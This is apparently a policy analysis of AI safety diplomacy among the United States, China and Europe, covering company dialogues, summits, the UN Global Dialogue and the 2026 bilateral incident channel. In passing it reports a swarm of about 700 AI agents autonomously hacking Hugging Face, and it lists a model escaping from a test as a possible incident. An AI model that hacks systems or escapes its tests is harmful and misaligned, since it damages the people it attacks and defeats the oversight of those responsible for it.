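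Company staff know things that outside scholars can't easily find out, such as which safeguards fail in practice. They can also act without waiting for a government. Many of the London statement's requests are for steps a developer can decide to take, such as removing dangerous biology from a model's training data, checking users' identities, or giving people who defend computer networks early access to a new model. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the Security Council that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again.

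The hardest step in unofficial diplomacy is getting ideas adopted by a ministry. In theory, companies that take part can skip this step, because they can change their own practice. But most company participants don't run their companies. Bowman, for example, is a researcher at Anthropic, and his signature doesn't bind the company. Even where senior executives signed, progress across the industry has been limited. According to a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review, only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year.

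### Why companies hold back

A technical conversation can quickly become a security problem. At a private dialogue hosted by the Carnegie Endowment in Singapore in April 2026, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic's staff for access to the company's Mythos model, and they refused. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* cites a New York Times report that the request alarmed the White House and that American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved it. The request may have had a defensive purpose, since China could use Mythos to find flaws in its own software, but the same access would help someone planning an attack.

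American companies also suspect their Chinese rivals of copying them through "distillation", in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one. This is much cheaper than starting from scratch. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that on 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to do this. Beijing called the accusation groundless. An American company that expects copying has a strong reason not to let Chinese engineers probe its models, even for safety.

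There is suspicion on the Chinese side too. After China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude, according to Tsinghua University. On 14 May 2026, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Beijing, Anthropic published a report that warned of Chinese laboratories exploiting loopholes in export controls, according to Fudan University. A Chinese engineer at a safety meeting may reasonably think Anthropic wants to keep its Chinese rivals behind.

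Export controls can also shut out Europeans. In June 2026 the American government stopped Anthropic from offering Mythos and another model, Fable 5, to anyone who wasn't a US national, according to Fortune (2026). Such a restriction rules out joint testing with most foreign laboratories, even if the companies want it.

Useful safety reports make trade secrets harder to protect. A company reveals little by reporting only that its model passed its tests. Explaining how testers got round the safeguards would help another company fix the same weakness, but it might also reveal how the model works or help a hacker.

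A joint promise by rival companies to delay stronger models might also break American and European competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they sell. Telling a rival about an accident is much less likely to break the law. The London scientists wanted governments and developers to set the thresholds for delay together and write them into law, which would reduce the legal risk.

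Companies also tend to prefer safety measures that suit their business. Amodei and Altman called for extensive testing and verification. Roytburg points out that well-funded companies can most easily afford these measures. At the same Security Council meeting, Clément Delangue, who runs the open-source platform Hugging Face, argued that the greater danger was a few companies and countries controlling AI. Their arguments may be right, but participants in a forum will get a one-sided account of the risks if the only companies represented are those that sell closed models, or only those that release open ones.

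### Who brings the companies together

Governments and non-profits host most of the forums where these firms meet. Singapore's government brought together more than 100 experts from 11 countries in 2025 to agree on priorities for safety research, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. The updated priorities, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), cover tests for loss of control and secure facilities for running them. Research priorities are easier to agree on than what companies must disclose.

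The Paris Peace Forum, a French non-profit, has consulted leading AI companies and cybersecurity firms since 2024. These consultations led to the Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026), the first white paper of a network that aims to collect shared evidence of how attackers use AI. Such evidence would be more useful if Chinese companies took part, but the paper names no Chinese AI developer among the groups consulted.

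American and Chinese companies have also written joint security standards through the World Digital Technology Academy in Geneva, according to GZERO Media. The standards cover problems such as data leaks and model tampering, which every company wants to avoid and can discuss without revealing its most advanced work.

### The Shanghai conference

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai is much larger than any of these forums. Five Chinese ministries and agencies organise it with the city government. It is a trade fair, a diplomatic event and a safety forum.

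The trade fair is the biggest part of WAIC. In July 2026 more than 400,000 people visited, and buyers announced 20.36 billion yuan ($3 billion) of intended purchases, a quarter more than the year before, according to China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 there.

Beijing also uses the conference to build support abroad. Xi gave the keynote address in 2026, and the president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand attended, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). Twenty-nine countries, none of them a major Western democracy, signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed at the 2025 conference.

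Safety has become more prominent on the main stage. In 2025 the conference held its first plenary session on the subject, where the head of CAICT warned that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological and nuclear materials. Safety was still a small part of the wider programme. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on safety and governance among more than 100 smaller forums in 2025, up from 15 the year before. In 2026 Tse told Sixth Tone that he had noticed more discussion of cybersecurity in China.

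This mixture has advantages. A large fair with Xi or the premier on stage attracts executives and officials who would not attend a safety workshop, and foreign scientists can meet them while in town. Hinton met a vice minister of science during the 2025 conference. The fourth scientists' dialogue finished the day before the conference opened. People from industry attended a private workshop on early warnings and AI crises that Concordia AI, Carnegie, Tsinghua and others held alongside the conference.

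It also makes public statements harder to interpret than those at an ordinary dialogue, because a Chinese executive who praises safety may be reassuring customers as well as following policy.

### Shared tests and incident reports

No forum is publicly known to have led to a regular exchange of test results or incident reports among American, Chinese and European companies. The 2025 Shanghai conference's action plan called for shared testing platforms and a global system for sharing information about threats, but it named no government body to carry this out. In July 2026 CAICT invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating models. The invitation will matter only if leading foreign developers contribute results.

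Publishing results without waiting for an exchange has worked better. Along with its risk framework, the Shanghai AI Laboratory released a long report on whether 18 leading models showed signs of having crossed its red lines or coming close. An American engineer can read the report and try to repeat the tests, which requires much less trust than accepting a company's promise.

Companies already share some sensitive information when their interests coincide. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchange information to detect attempts to copy their models, according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026). But this cooperation is directed against Chinese firms. Exchanges about safety are difficult even between American rivals. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #82*, report that earlier in the year Anthropic and OpenAI came close to a deal to stress-test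 each other's public models, but did not finalise it.

An attack in July 2026 showed why incident reports could be useful. A swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face. Delangue told the Security Council that the safeguards on closed American models blocked his team's attempts to defend itself with them, so it used an open Chinese model instead. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company, its engineers might have suspected the American government. A prompt report from OpenAI could have corrected that mistake, if the Chinese side could check enough of it against its own records.

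Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council in September for a way to share reports or alerts about such incidents. The American proposal for a government alert system, which led to the incident channel, did not obviously include companies. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was a key missing element. Leaving companies out could slow warnings, because the company running an AI system will often know about an accident before its government does.

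According to China Daily, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested in October 2026 that the United States and China begin with "selective sharing" of limited information, including discussions of incidents that are already public. For example, engineers from both countries could go through the Hugging Face attack and compare how they would have detected it, without either side handing over a model or revealing a new weakness.

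## Europe's channels and the multilateral forums

European and Chinese officials meet to discuss AI less often than the Brookings and Tsinghua experts, who have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks. The EU and China launched a High-level Digital Dialogue in 2020, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission and China hold second high-level digital dialogue*. It has had only two known meetings. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, chaired the second in Beijing in September 2023 with the Chinese vice-premier Zhang Guoqing.

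The meeting covered AI alongside online platforms, industrial data and the safety of products sold online, according to *EU-China* (2023), a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The Commission explained its new digital laws, Press Club Brussels reported, and Jourová raised a UN report on the use of AI against human rights in Xinjiang (ANSA, 2023). The two sides agreed to resume an older dialogue on information technology, IAPP (2023) reported, and the commissioner Thierry Breton called the meeting a chance to introduce "our comprehensive digital rulebook". Such a meeting can correct Chinese misperceptions of European law, but it is much less than a negotiation of joint rules.

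The digital dialogue seems to have lapsed. When EU leaders met Xi in July 2025, the EU said its recent dialogues with China had led to progress on subjects such as emissions trading, financial regulation and drug precursors. The list, reproduced by the Spanish documentation centre CDE Almería, does not mention AI. Since then the two sides have put more effort into trade. In June 2026 they agreed on a new consultation mechanism with four working groups (Ng, 2026, *China, EU turn to dialogue in pragmatic bid to manage deepening tensions*). The EU's trade commissioner was in Beijing again in October.

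Advisory bodies have talked more regularly. The EU's Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and civil society, holds a round table with its Chinese counterpart, though neither body can commit a government. 王 (2026), in *China und EU streben nach stärker gesicherter Technologieentwicklung*, reports that participants at the 21st meeting, in Hangzhou in September 2026, discussed AI safety and how AI will affect jobs.

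### Britain, France and Germany

Britain has gone further than the EU. In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, Singer (2024) argued that AI safety was one of the few areas where British and Chinese security interests had aligned. In February 2025 the two foreign ministers agreed to cooperate more on AI, according to CGTN (2025), and officials held an AI dialogue in Beijing on 20 May.

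*China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a statement from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Sun Xiaobo, head of the ministry's arms control department, and Chris Jones of the British Foreign Office chaired the talks. The two sides agreed to stay in touch about global AI governance and to help developing countries build their capacity. The statement does not mention accidents, testing or weapons, although an arms control official led the Chinese side.

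A second round may have followed exactly a year later. MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026) reports a meeting in Beijing on 20 May 2026 with the same chairs and agencies. The details match the first meeting so closely that the report could be a misdated account of it. Two weeks after the reported date, the British foreign secretary listed AI among areas for cooperation, according to *The 11th China-UK Strategic Dialogue Held in Beijing* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, but the Chinese account mentions no recent AI talks.

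Another British channel, the Cyber Dialogue, deals more directly with conflict. British and Chinese security officials set it up after a series of hacking accusations, according to Bloomberg's *UK and China Set Up Forum on Cyberattacks to Lower Tensions* (2026). Anonymous sources said officials could use it to discuss deterrence privately and stop incidents from escalating. Neither government had made the agreement public, so outsiders can't tell how often the forum meets.

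Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, wants something similar for AI. On 5 December 2026 she told a conference in Doha that "we can agree on crisis hotlines and incident reporting" with China, according to Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6’s chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026). She also described China as a security challenge and announced no agreement or timetable. She argues from shared interest rather than trust, because a model released in one country can quickly reach users in another.

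France and Germany have each issued a joint declaration with China, but neither is publicly known to have held a series of official talks with it on AI risks. Presidents Macron and Xi issued a declaration on AI and global governance in Paris in May 2024. The following month, Germany's digital minister signed a declaration in Beijing on data transfers between the two countries, which mainly concerned German companies in China.

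### The lapsed transatlantic council

Europe's main official channel to Washington on technology, the EU–US Trade and Technology Council, has also stopped. It began in 2021 and met six times, most recently in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024. Table.Media's *Review of the EU-US TTC* (2024) described that meeting as the last "for the time being", and Eunews' *The EU-US Trade and Technology Council bear fruit* explained that both sides were pausing for elections.

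The EU-US Trade and Technology Council had achieved more on AI than the EU's dialogue with China. In 2023 its experts published joint definitions of 65 AI terms, a step the Brookings and Tsinghua teams avoided by each writing its own glossary. Brattberg, in *Adaptation or Atrophy?*, credits the council with helping to coordinate sanctions after Russia invaded Ukraine. But CEPA, a think tank in Washington, noted at the start of 2024 that the two sides were regulating technology at different speeds.

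After President Trump returned to office, tariffs dominated the relationship. The two sides issued a joint statement on trade in August 2025. That November, EU ministers discussed supply chains and economic security over lunch with the American commerce secretary and trade representative, according to the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade), 24 November 2025* (2025). The EU and the United States, close allies with a shared AI vocabulary, had therefore let their channel lapse within a year of its last meeting, while the American and Soviet navies kept theirs going through the 1980s. Whether a channel survived seems to have depended more on both governments still wanting its task done than on how well they got on.

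### Europeans as the third side

Europeans take part in several unofficial dialogues between Americans and Chinese, although it is often unclear whether they are participants or hosts. Geneva is a popular venue. The Shaikh Group held its 2023 meetings between Western AI companies and Chinese experts there, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, the mediation organisation behind the draft code of conduct for military AI, is based in the city. The scientists' dialogues have met in Oxford, Venice and London, and Europeans have signed their statements.

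UN conferences also give participants in two-sided dialogues somewhere to meet. Edelman recorded his interview with Brookings alongside a UN conference on AI and security in Geneva. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue met in Munich in February 2026, but Europe was only the location.

The dialogues differ most visibly in their subjects. The American–Chinese dialogues began with weapons and military crises, while the scientists and the companies in Geneva concentrated on how to keep advanced AI under control. The participants' professions and the year of the meeting explain this difference at least as well as European participation does. The Brookings–Tsinghua group moved towards loss of control without adding a European side, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue worked on weapons.

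A third side could still help in ways that published agendas don't show. A European engineer who has worked under both American and Chinese rules might notice that two objections are about the same problem. Europeans could also keep a conversation going when sanctions keep the other two sides apart. But an American who would admit a weakness in a weapon to one Chinese counterpart may say less in front of ten other people.

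Nobody appears to have tested whether including Europeans changes the substance of talks between Americans and Chinese. A convener could take one crisis exercise, such as the Thailand group's scenario of an accident in which a pilot died, and run it repeatedly with similar groups of Americans and Chinese, adding Europeans to half of them. If the groups with Europeans accepted different remedies, the Europeans' presence would have changed the substance.

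Leaving China out has a clearer drawback. The Forum for Cooperation on AI, which Brookings runs with a Brussels think tank, brings together officials and experts from the EU, the United States and several of their partners. Tanner and colleagues report that participants at its July 2026 session disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously without evidence of AGI. Had Chinese participants been there, the others could have questioned them, though this might not have settled the matter.

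### Seven summits and two great powers

Britain invited China to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, over objections from some of its own politicians. Three more summits in that series followed. The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series on military AI. The texts from both series are voluntary.

| Summit | Endorsed the main text | United States | China |
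|---|---|---|---|
| **General AI** | | | |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes |
| **Military AI** | | | |
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 countries | Yes | Yes |
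| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 countries | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries attending | No | No |

If repeated meetings produced convergence, the United States and China should have endorsed the same text more often at later summits, and those texts should have contained more demanding commitments. They endorsed the same text at three of the seven summits, and two of those three were the first in their series.

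New Delhi is the exception. Both powers again signed a common text there, and it had three times as many signatories as the Bletchley declaration. But the Bletchley declaration had warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", while the New Delhi declaration was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI through voluntary cooperation, which committed governments to less. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the American delegation, said at the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

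Domestic politics explains the American changes better than anything that happened at the meetings. The Biden administration sent Vice President Kamala Harris to Britain and endorsed the early texts. Her successor, JD Vance, went to Paris, warned Europeans that too much regulation could kill the industry, and did not sign the declaration. Britain did not sign either, saying that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. China, which had sent a vice-minister of science to lead its delegation at Bletchley, sent Zhang Guoqing to Paris and signed. It kept a lower profile in New Delhi, where the summit fell in the week of the Chinese New Year.

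Support has declined more clearly at the military summits. At the third, fewer than half of the countries present backed even a modest request that humans remain responsible for AI weapons. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, compared the governments' position to a prisoner's dilemma, since they wanted responsible rules but feared that limits on their own forces would help rivals. If misperception causes this problem, dialogue should reduce it, but three summits had not reduced it enough to keep the original signatories together.

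The format of talks seems to matter. In September 2024, China declined to endorse the Seoul text, which included a call for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Two months later, in Lima, Xi accepted much the same principle in a statement with Biden. A refusal at a large summit is therefore poor evidence of what China will accept in private negotiations. The comparison doesn't prove that Beijing prefers to deal with Washington alone, because China may have objected to other parts of the longer Seoul text.

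These summits are also a weak test of whether repeated contact builds understanding. In the naval reviews of the Cold War, the same two navies met every year to discuss the same problem. Each AI summit had a new host, a different guest list and often a new purpose, as the series moved from "safety" to "action" to "impact". Holding more summits did not make governments agree, but a more consistent series might have done better.

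The summits may have had more effect on vocabulary. Governments at Bletchley commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. According to Tanner and colleagues, participants in the July forum said that the report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk now appear in Chinese AI law. If so, ideas from a summit process reached Chinese policy. But the remark is anonymous and second-hand, and using the same categories of risk doesn't mean that anyone has accepted shared limits on AI.

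### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could take part, and EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) reports that representatives from more than 170 countries did. The General Assembly had created the dialogue to discuss cooperation and share experience, so there was no treaty or declaration to sign.

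The United States took part at working level, with Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, speaking about adoption and economic growth. Roberto Viola, the Commission's top official for digital policy, spoke for the EU. In EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), he asks for a credible scientific baseline and warns of a "race to the bottom". Germany's digital minister endorsed the EU statement and then gave a national one, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

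The EU's test of success was undemanding. Viola said the dialogue would succeed if it brought clarity and participants showed they were willing to keep working together. By that standard, agreeing to meet again counts as success, but even that is uncertain because the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

In the preparatory consultations, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This division has little to do with Washington and Beijing. A poorer country without advanced AI of its own may reasonably care more about getting access to the technology than about developers in California losing control of a model. Repeated meetings could help each group understand the other without changing either's priorities.

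The dialogue can draw on a separate scientific panel of 40 members, which presented its first report in Geneva. The panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. This makes the panel easier for rival governments to accept, but those governments must work out the policies themselves.

China says the UN should be the "main channel" for governing AI. Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) reports that a journalist asked in September 2026 whether China's new dialogue with Washington meant its position had changed. A foreign ministry spokesman restated the position and also defended the bilateral talks. Participants in the July forum doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the United States and China first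 cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving open-weight models. If they are right, the large forums depend on progress between Washington and Beijing and are unlikely to create it.

### Bridge or regulator?

Some European politicians hope to make that progress themselves. In September 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed using Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to broker a global agreement on AI. He presented Britain as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

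Bletchley is the best evidence for this view, because a European government got the United States and China to endorse a text that mentioned catastrophic harm. Britain can also offer technical help through its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. In her Doha speech, Metreweli asked developers from Silicon Valley to Shanghai to let independent testers examine their models before release (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*). China might accept a test result from a third country more readily than an American one, if it believed the testers were independent of the United States.

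It is hard to see most European governments as neutral mediators between the United States and China. In June 2026 the EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. No Western country has joined the AI organisation that China is setting up. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands has restricted sales of these machines to China under American pressure. Control over this equipment gives Europe influence over China's AI industry, but the Netherlands is not a neutral mediator while it withholds the machines from one side.

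Europe also has interests that conflict with Washington's. The EU regulates American companies through its AI Act, while European businesses depend on American models. After Washington held back Anthropic's Fable 5, many members of Pax Silica wanted reassurance that they would keep access to such models. In the same period, the EU delayed the act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. The UN panel found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China about 15%, and all other countries together about 10%.

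Charles Michel, a former president of the European Council, is more hopeful about relations with China. In China Daily's *Collaboration seen as key to shaping the future of AI* (2026), he says that Europe and China have different approaches but a common objective, which includes technological capacity, competitiveness and a place in the future economy. But competitors can share all of these aims, which give Europe a reason to build its own AI industry and only a limited reason to mediate.

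Europe looks more like a regulator with its own interests than a mediator between the United States and China. It can host meetings, supply test results and set conditions for companies that want to sell there. There is little evidence that it can change what Washington and Beijing will accept from each other, and since September 2026 the two have had an agreement to talk about AI directly. Britain, which is outside the EU and has its own talks with Beijing, has a somewhat better claim to be a mediator, though it is also a close American ally.

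Burnham's plan will test this. The proposed Manchester Compact would call for incident reporting, independent safety checks and the ability for humans to intervene in advanced AI systems, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain intends to seek this agreement before passing its own AI law. That avoids holding British companies to rules that foreign rivals can ignore, but Britain will be asking others to accept safeguards it has not yet made compulsory at home.

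American resistance began before the plan was public. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, quotes a White House official saying that Washington would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. The compact might avoid this objection by relying on existing national agencies. ENIKOS's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, also cites China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a tight timetable as obstacles.

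Signatures from both the United States and China would show that Britain had found wording they could both accept, as it did at Bletchley. Incident reporting would be a harder test, because each government would have to tell the other about a failure it would rather hide.

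## Official US–China talks on cyber security and AI, 2013 to 2026

American and Chinese officials argued about hacking for a decade before they held talks on AI. In 2015 their presidents promised that neither government would steal companies' secrets for commercial gain. Private security firms counted Chinese break-ins before and after this promise, so outsiders could compare it with what happened next. The later agreements on AI are much harder to check.

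### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

The United States accepts that governments spy on each other for national security, but it objected to China's hacking because much of it helped Chinese companies. In February 2013 the American security firm Mandiant traced years of such hacking to a unit of the Chinese military, and in June President Obama raised the problem with Xi Jinping at a summit in California. Edward Snowden's leaks about American spying made the complaint harder to press. A US–China working group on cyber security met that summer, but China suspended it in May 2014, after the Justice Department charged five Chinese officers with hacking American companies.

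Obama turned to the threat of sanctions. In April 2015 he signed an order that allowed them against foreign hackers, and by September newspapers were reporting that his officials were preparing to impose them on Chinese companies. Xi, who was about to make a state visit, sent a senior security official to Washington for several days of talks.

On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. They also promised to help with each other's cybercrime investigations and to set up two high-level working groups and a hotline, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

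FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) tracked 72 hacking groups that the company, which by then owned Mandiant, suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. It found 262 break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them on American networks. According to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*, more than 70 break-ins were active in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016.

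Much of that fall came before the agreement. Between April 2014 and July 2015, the number of active break-ins fell by about 30, or two a month. At that pace, it would have reached about 20 by May 2016, but the actual figure was under five. On this rough calculation, whatever changed after July 2015 accounts for about 15 of the total fall of 65, or nearly a quarter. If the number had instead kept falling by the same percentage each month, the share would be about a third.

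### Why the break-ins fell

FireEye thought several pressures had been building for years. Xi was bringing China's scattered military hackers under central control and punishing officials who used state resources for their own purposes. American reports had exposed the hackers' methods, and the indictments and the threat of sanctions had made the consequences of getting caught more serious. FireEye also suspected that some groups had paused before Xi's visit to avoid embarrassing him.

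Others gave the agreement more credit. CyberScoop reported that the decline sped up shortly before and after the announcement. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, told Fortune (2016) that all the causes had contributed.

The change in targets is better evidence that the agreement mattered. A FireEye analyst wrote in Lawfare that colleagues had seen a "dramatic decrease" in hacking of biotechnology, drug and farming companies after September 2015. The agreement covered commercial theft, so it should have reduced this kind of hacking in particular, whereas a military reorganisation could have reduced any kind. But their study was internal, so outsiders couldn't check it.

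FireEye's count covers mainly its own customers' networks, and one sceptic told The Christian Science Monitor that the sample was too small to establish a rise or a fall. The hackers may also have become harder to detect. Even confirmed break-ins could be hard to classify. Between August 2015 and March 2016, one group collected files on navigation software from an American technology company. Such software is useful in both missiles and commercial products, so it is unclear whether the theft broke the agreement.

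US Assistant Attorney General John Carlin confirmed FireEye's findings, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, but another senior official told Fortune in June 2016 that the US government was not ready to say China was fully complying. The two governments had just held a second round of talks on the details. China sent senior leaders even though the American secretary of homeland security had withdrawn after a mass shooting in Orlando.

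The improvement didn't last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement, and the Justice Department soon charged two more Chinese hackers.

The threat of sanctions probably gave Xi a reason to act, and the talks gave him terms he could accept without admitting anything. Nothing suggests that American and Chinese negotiators came to trust each other. The United States could rely on the promise for a while because companies were watching the networks and Obama could still impose sanctions.

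### Geneva and Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI at their summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, and the talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans came to discuss the misuse of AI, while the Chinese came to discuss American restrictions on technology. Washington had said beforehand that its export controls were not open to negotiation, so the American delegation could offer nothing on the subject Beijing cared about most.

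Ryan Hass, who handled China policy in Obama's White House, later called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" on the Brookings podcast. He said the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and of what they would achieve. His judgment is second-hand because he was not in government in 2024, but the Biden administration never held another round. The talks achieved only the most basic of the four outcomes, which was that a meeting took place.

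The Lima statement of November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons went further, because China took a new public position. Neither government can inspect the other's nuclear command system to check that humans remain in control. But each can expect the other to keep humans in control out of self-interest, because a leader who let a machine start a nuclear war would lose control over their own country's survival. That expectation is weaker for less clear-cut uses, such as software that warns of an incoming attack and recommends a response within minutes.

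President Trump returned to office two months later, and the official AI talks lapsed. In July 2026 the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the first on AI under his administration. They would come 28 months after the Geneva talks, and several of the unofficial dialogues continued during that gap.

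### Why the talks resumed

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A few days after he left, China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the specialists give much of the credit to Anthropic's Mythos model and its ability to find software flaws. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Chinese officials at first suspected American hype, or an excuse to deny China access, but later worried that American companies would keep such models to themselves while Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure stayed exposed. If Lee is right, officials in Beijing changed their minds because of a new product, while the two governments were holding no talks on AI.

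Both governments spoke of "strategic stability" in their accounts of the summit, but Liu, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the accounts and found that the two governments meant different things by it. The White House presented a set of practical deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine about how great powers should treat each other. This ambiguity let both leaders claim success, but it could cause trouble later if Beijing treats a new American chip restriction as a breach of the doctrine and Washington sees it as unrelated to the deals.

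Chinese commentators were also suspicious of American motives. According to Asia Times, state media and others said that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. An official who believed this would probably see an American safety proposal as an attempt to slow China down.

The two governments gave the AI talks to their trade negotiators, rather than to the diplomats and science officials who had run the Geneva talks. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai considered this practical because the trade teams had met often and had a fairly stable way of working. They also expected the AI talks to focus more on trade questions such as export controls. Repeated trade meetings had therefore made it easier to start talks on AI, without either government having to trust the other on that subject. The drawback is that trade negotiators are used to exchanging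 concessions, and may be tempted to withhold a safety measure that both countries need until they get something in return.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

The first official AI session since Geneva took place during trade talks in New York the weekend before Xi's state visit. Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026) reports that economic officials discussed a communication channel on Sunday 20 September. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the American side proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security.

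China and the United States held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The dialogue was part of the eighth round of those consultations, which also covered tariffs and new councils for trade and investment.

After Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the US and Chinese governments published nearly identical sentences about AI, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes together. Both announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would happen "by November 2026", while Beijing said "in November 2026".

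The two texts also use different names for the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text calls it AI throughout. The difference is minor, but it shows that American announcements of what Xi has agreed to do not always match what Beijing goes on to say or do.

Neither government defined what counts as an incident. Many events could qualify, such as a model escaping from a test, a criminal group using an American model against a Chinese bank, or an AI-controlled drone straying across a border. Berkowitz points out that it is also unclear what notice each side would have to give the other.

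The two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make the relationship depend less on the two leaders.

### What Xi agreed to in Shenzhen

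According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He also said he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries a Reuters report of the interview, in which Bessent described the agreement in three ways:

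- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These are very different commitments. An air-defence system that shoots down incoming missiles without human approval would break a rule about "any" military decision, but probably not one about major actions. A rule covering only the launch of an operation would be weaker still, since a general could approve an invasion and let AI choose every target afterwards.

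Beijing's published account of the meeting did not confirm any of these versions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Chinese leaders had been saying this since at least 2025. The account includes an agreement to draw up an action plan for strategic stability, but no agreement on military decisions.

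Governments often leave things out of such accounts, so this omission doesn't prove that Bessent was wrong. But Beijing had confirmed the September agreements within a day and included the nuclear statement in its account of the Lima meeting. Suppose someone starts out 80% confident in Bessent's version, and thinks that Beijing would leave out a real agreement 30% of the time and would never report one that Xi had not made. The omission should then lower their confidence to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.20), or about 55%.

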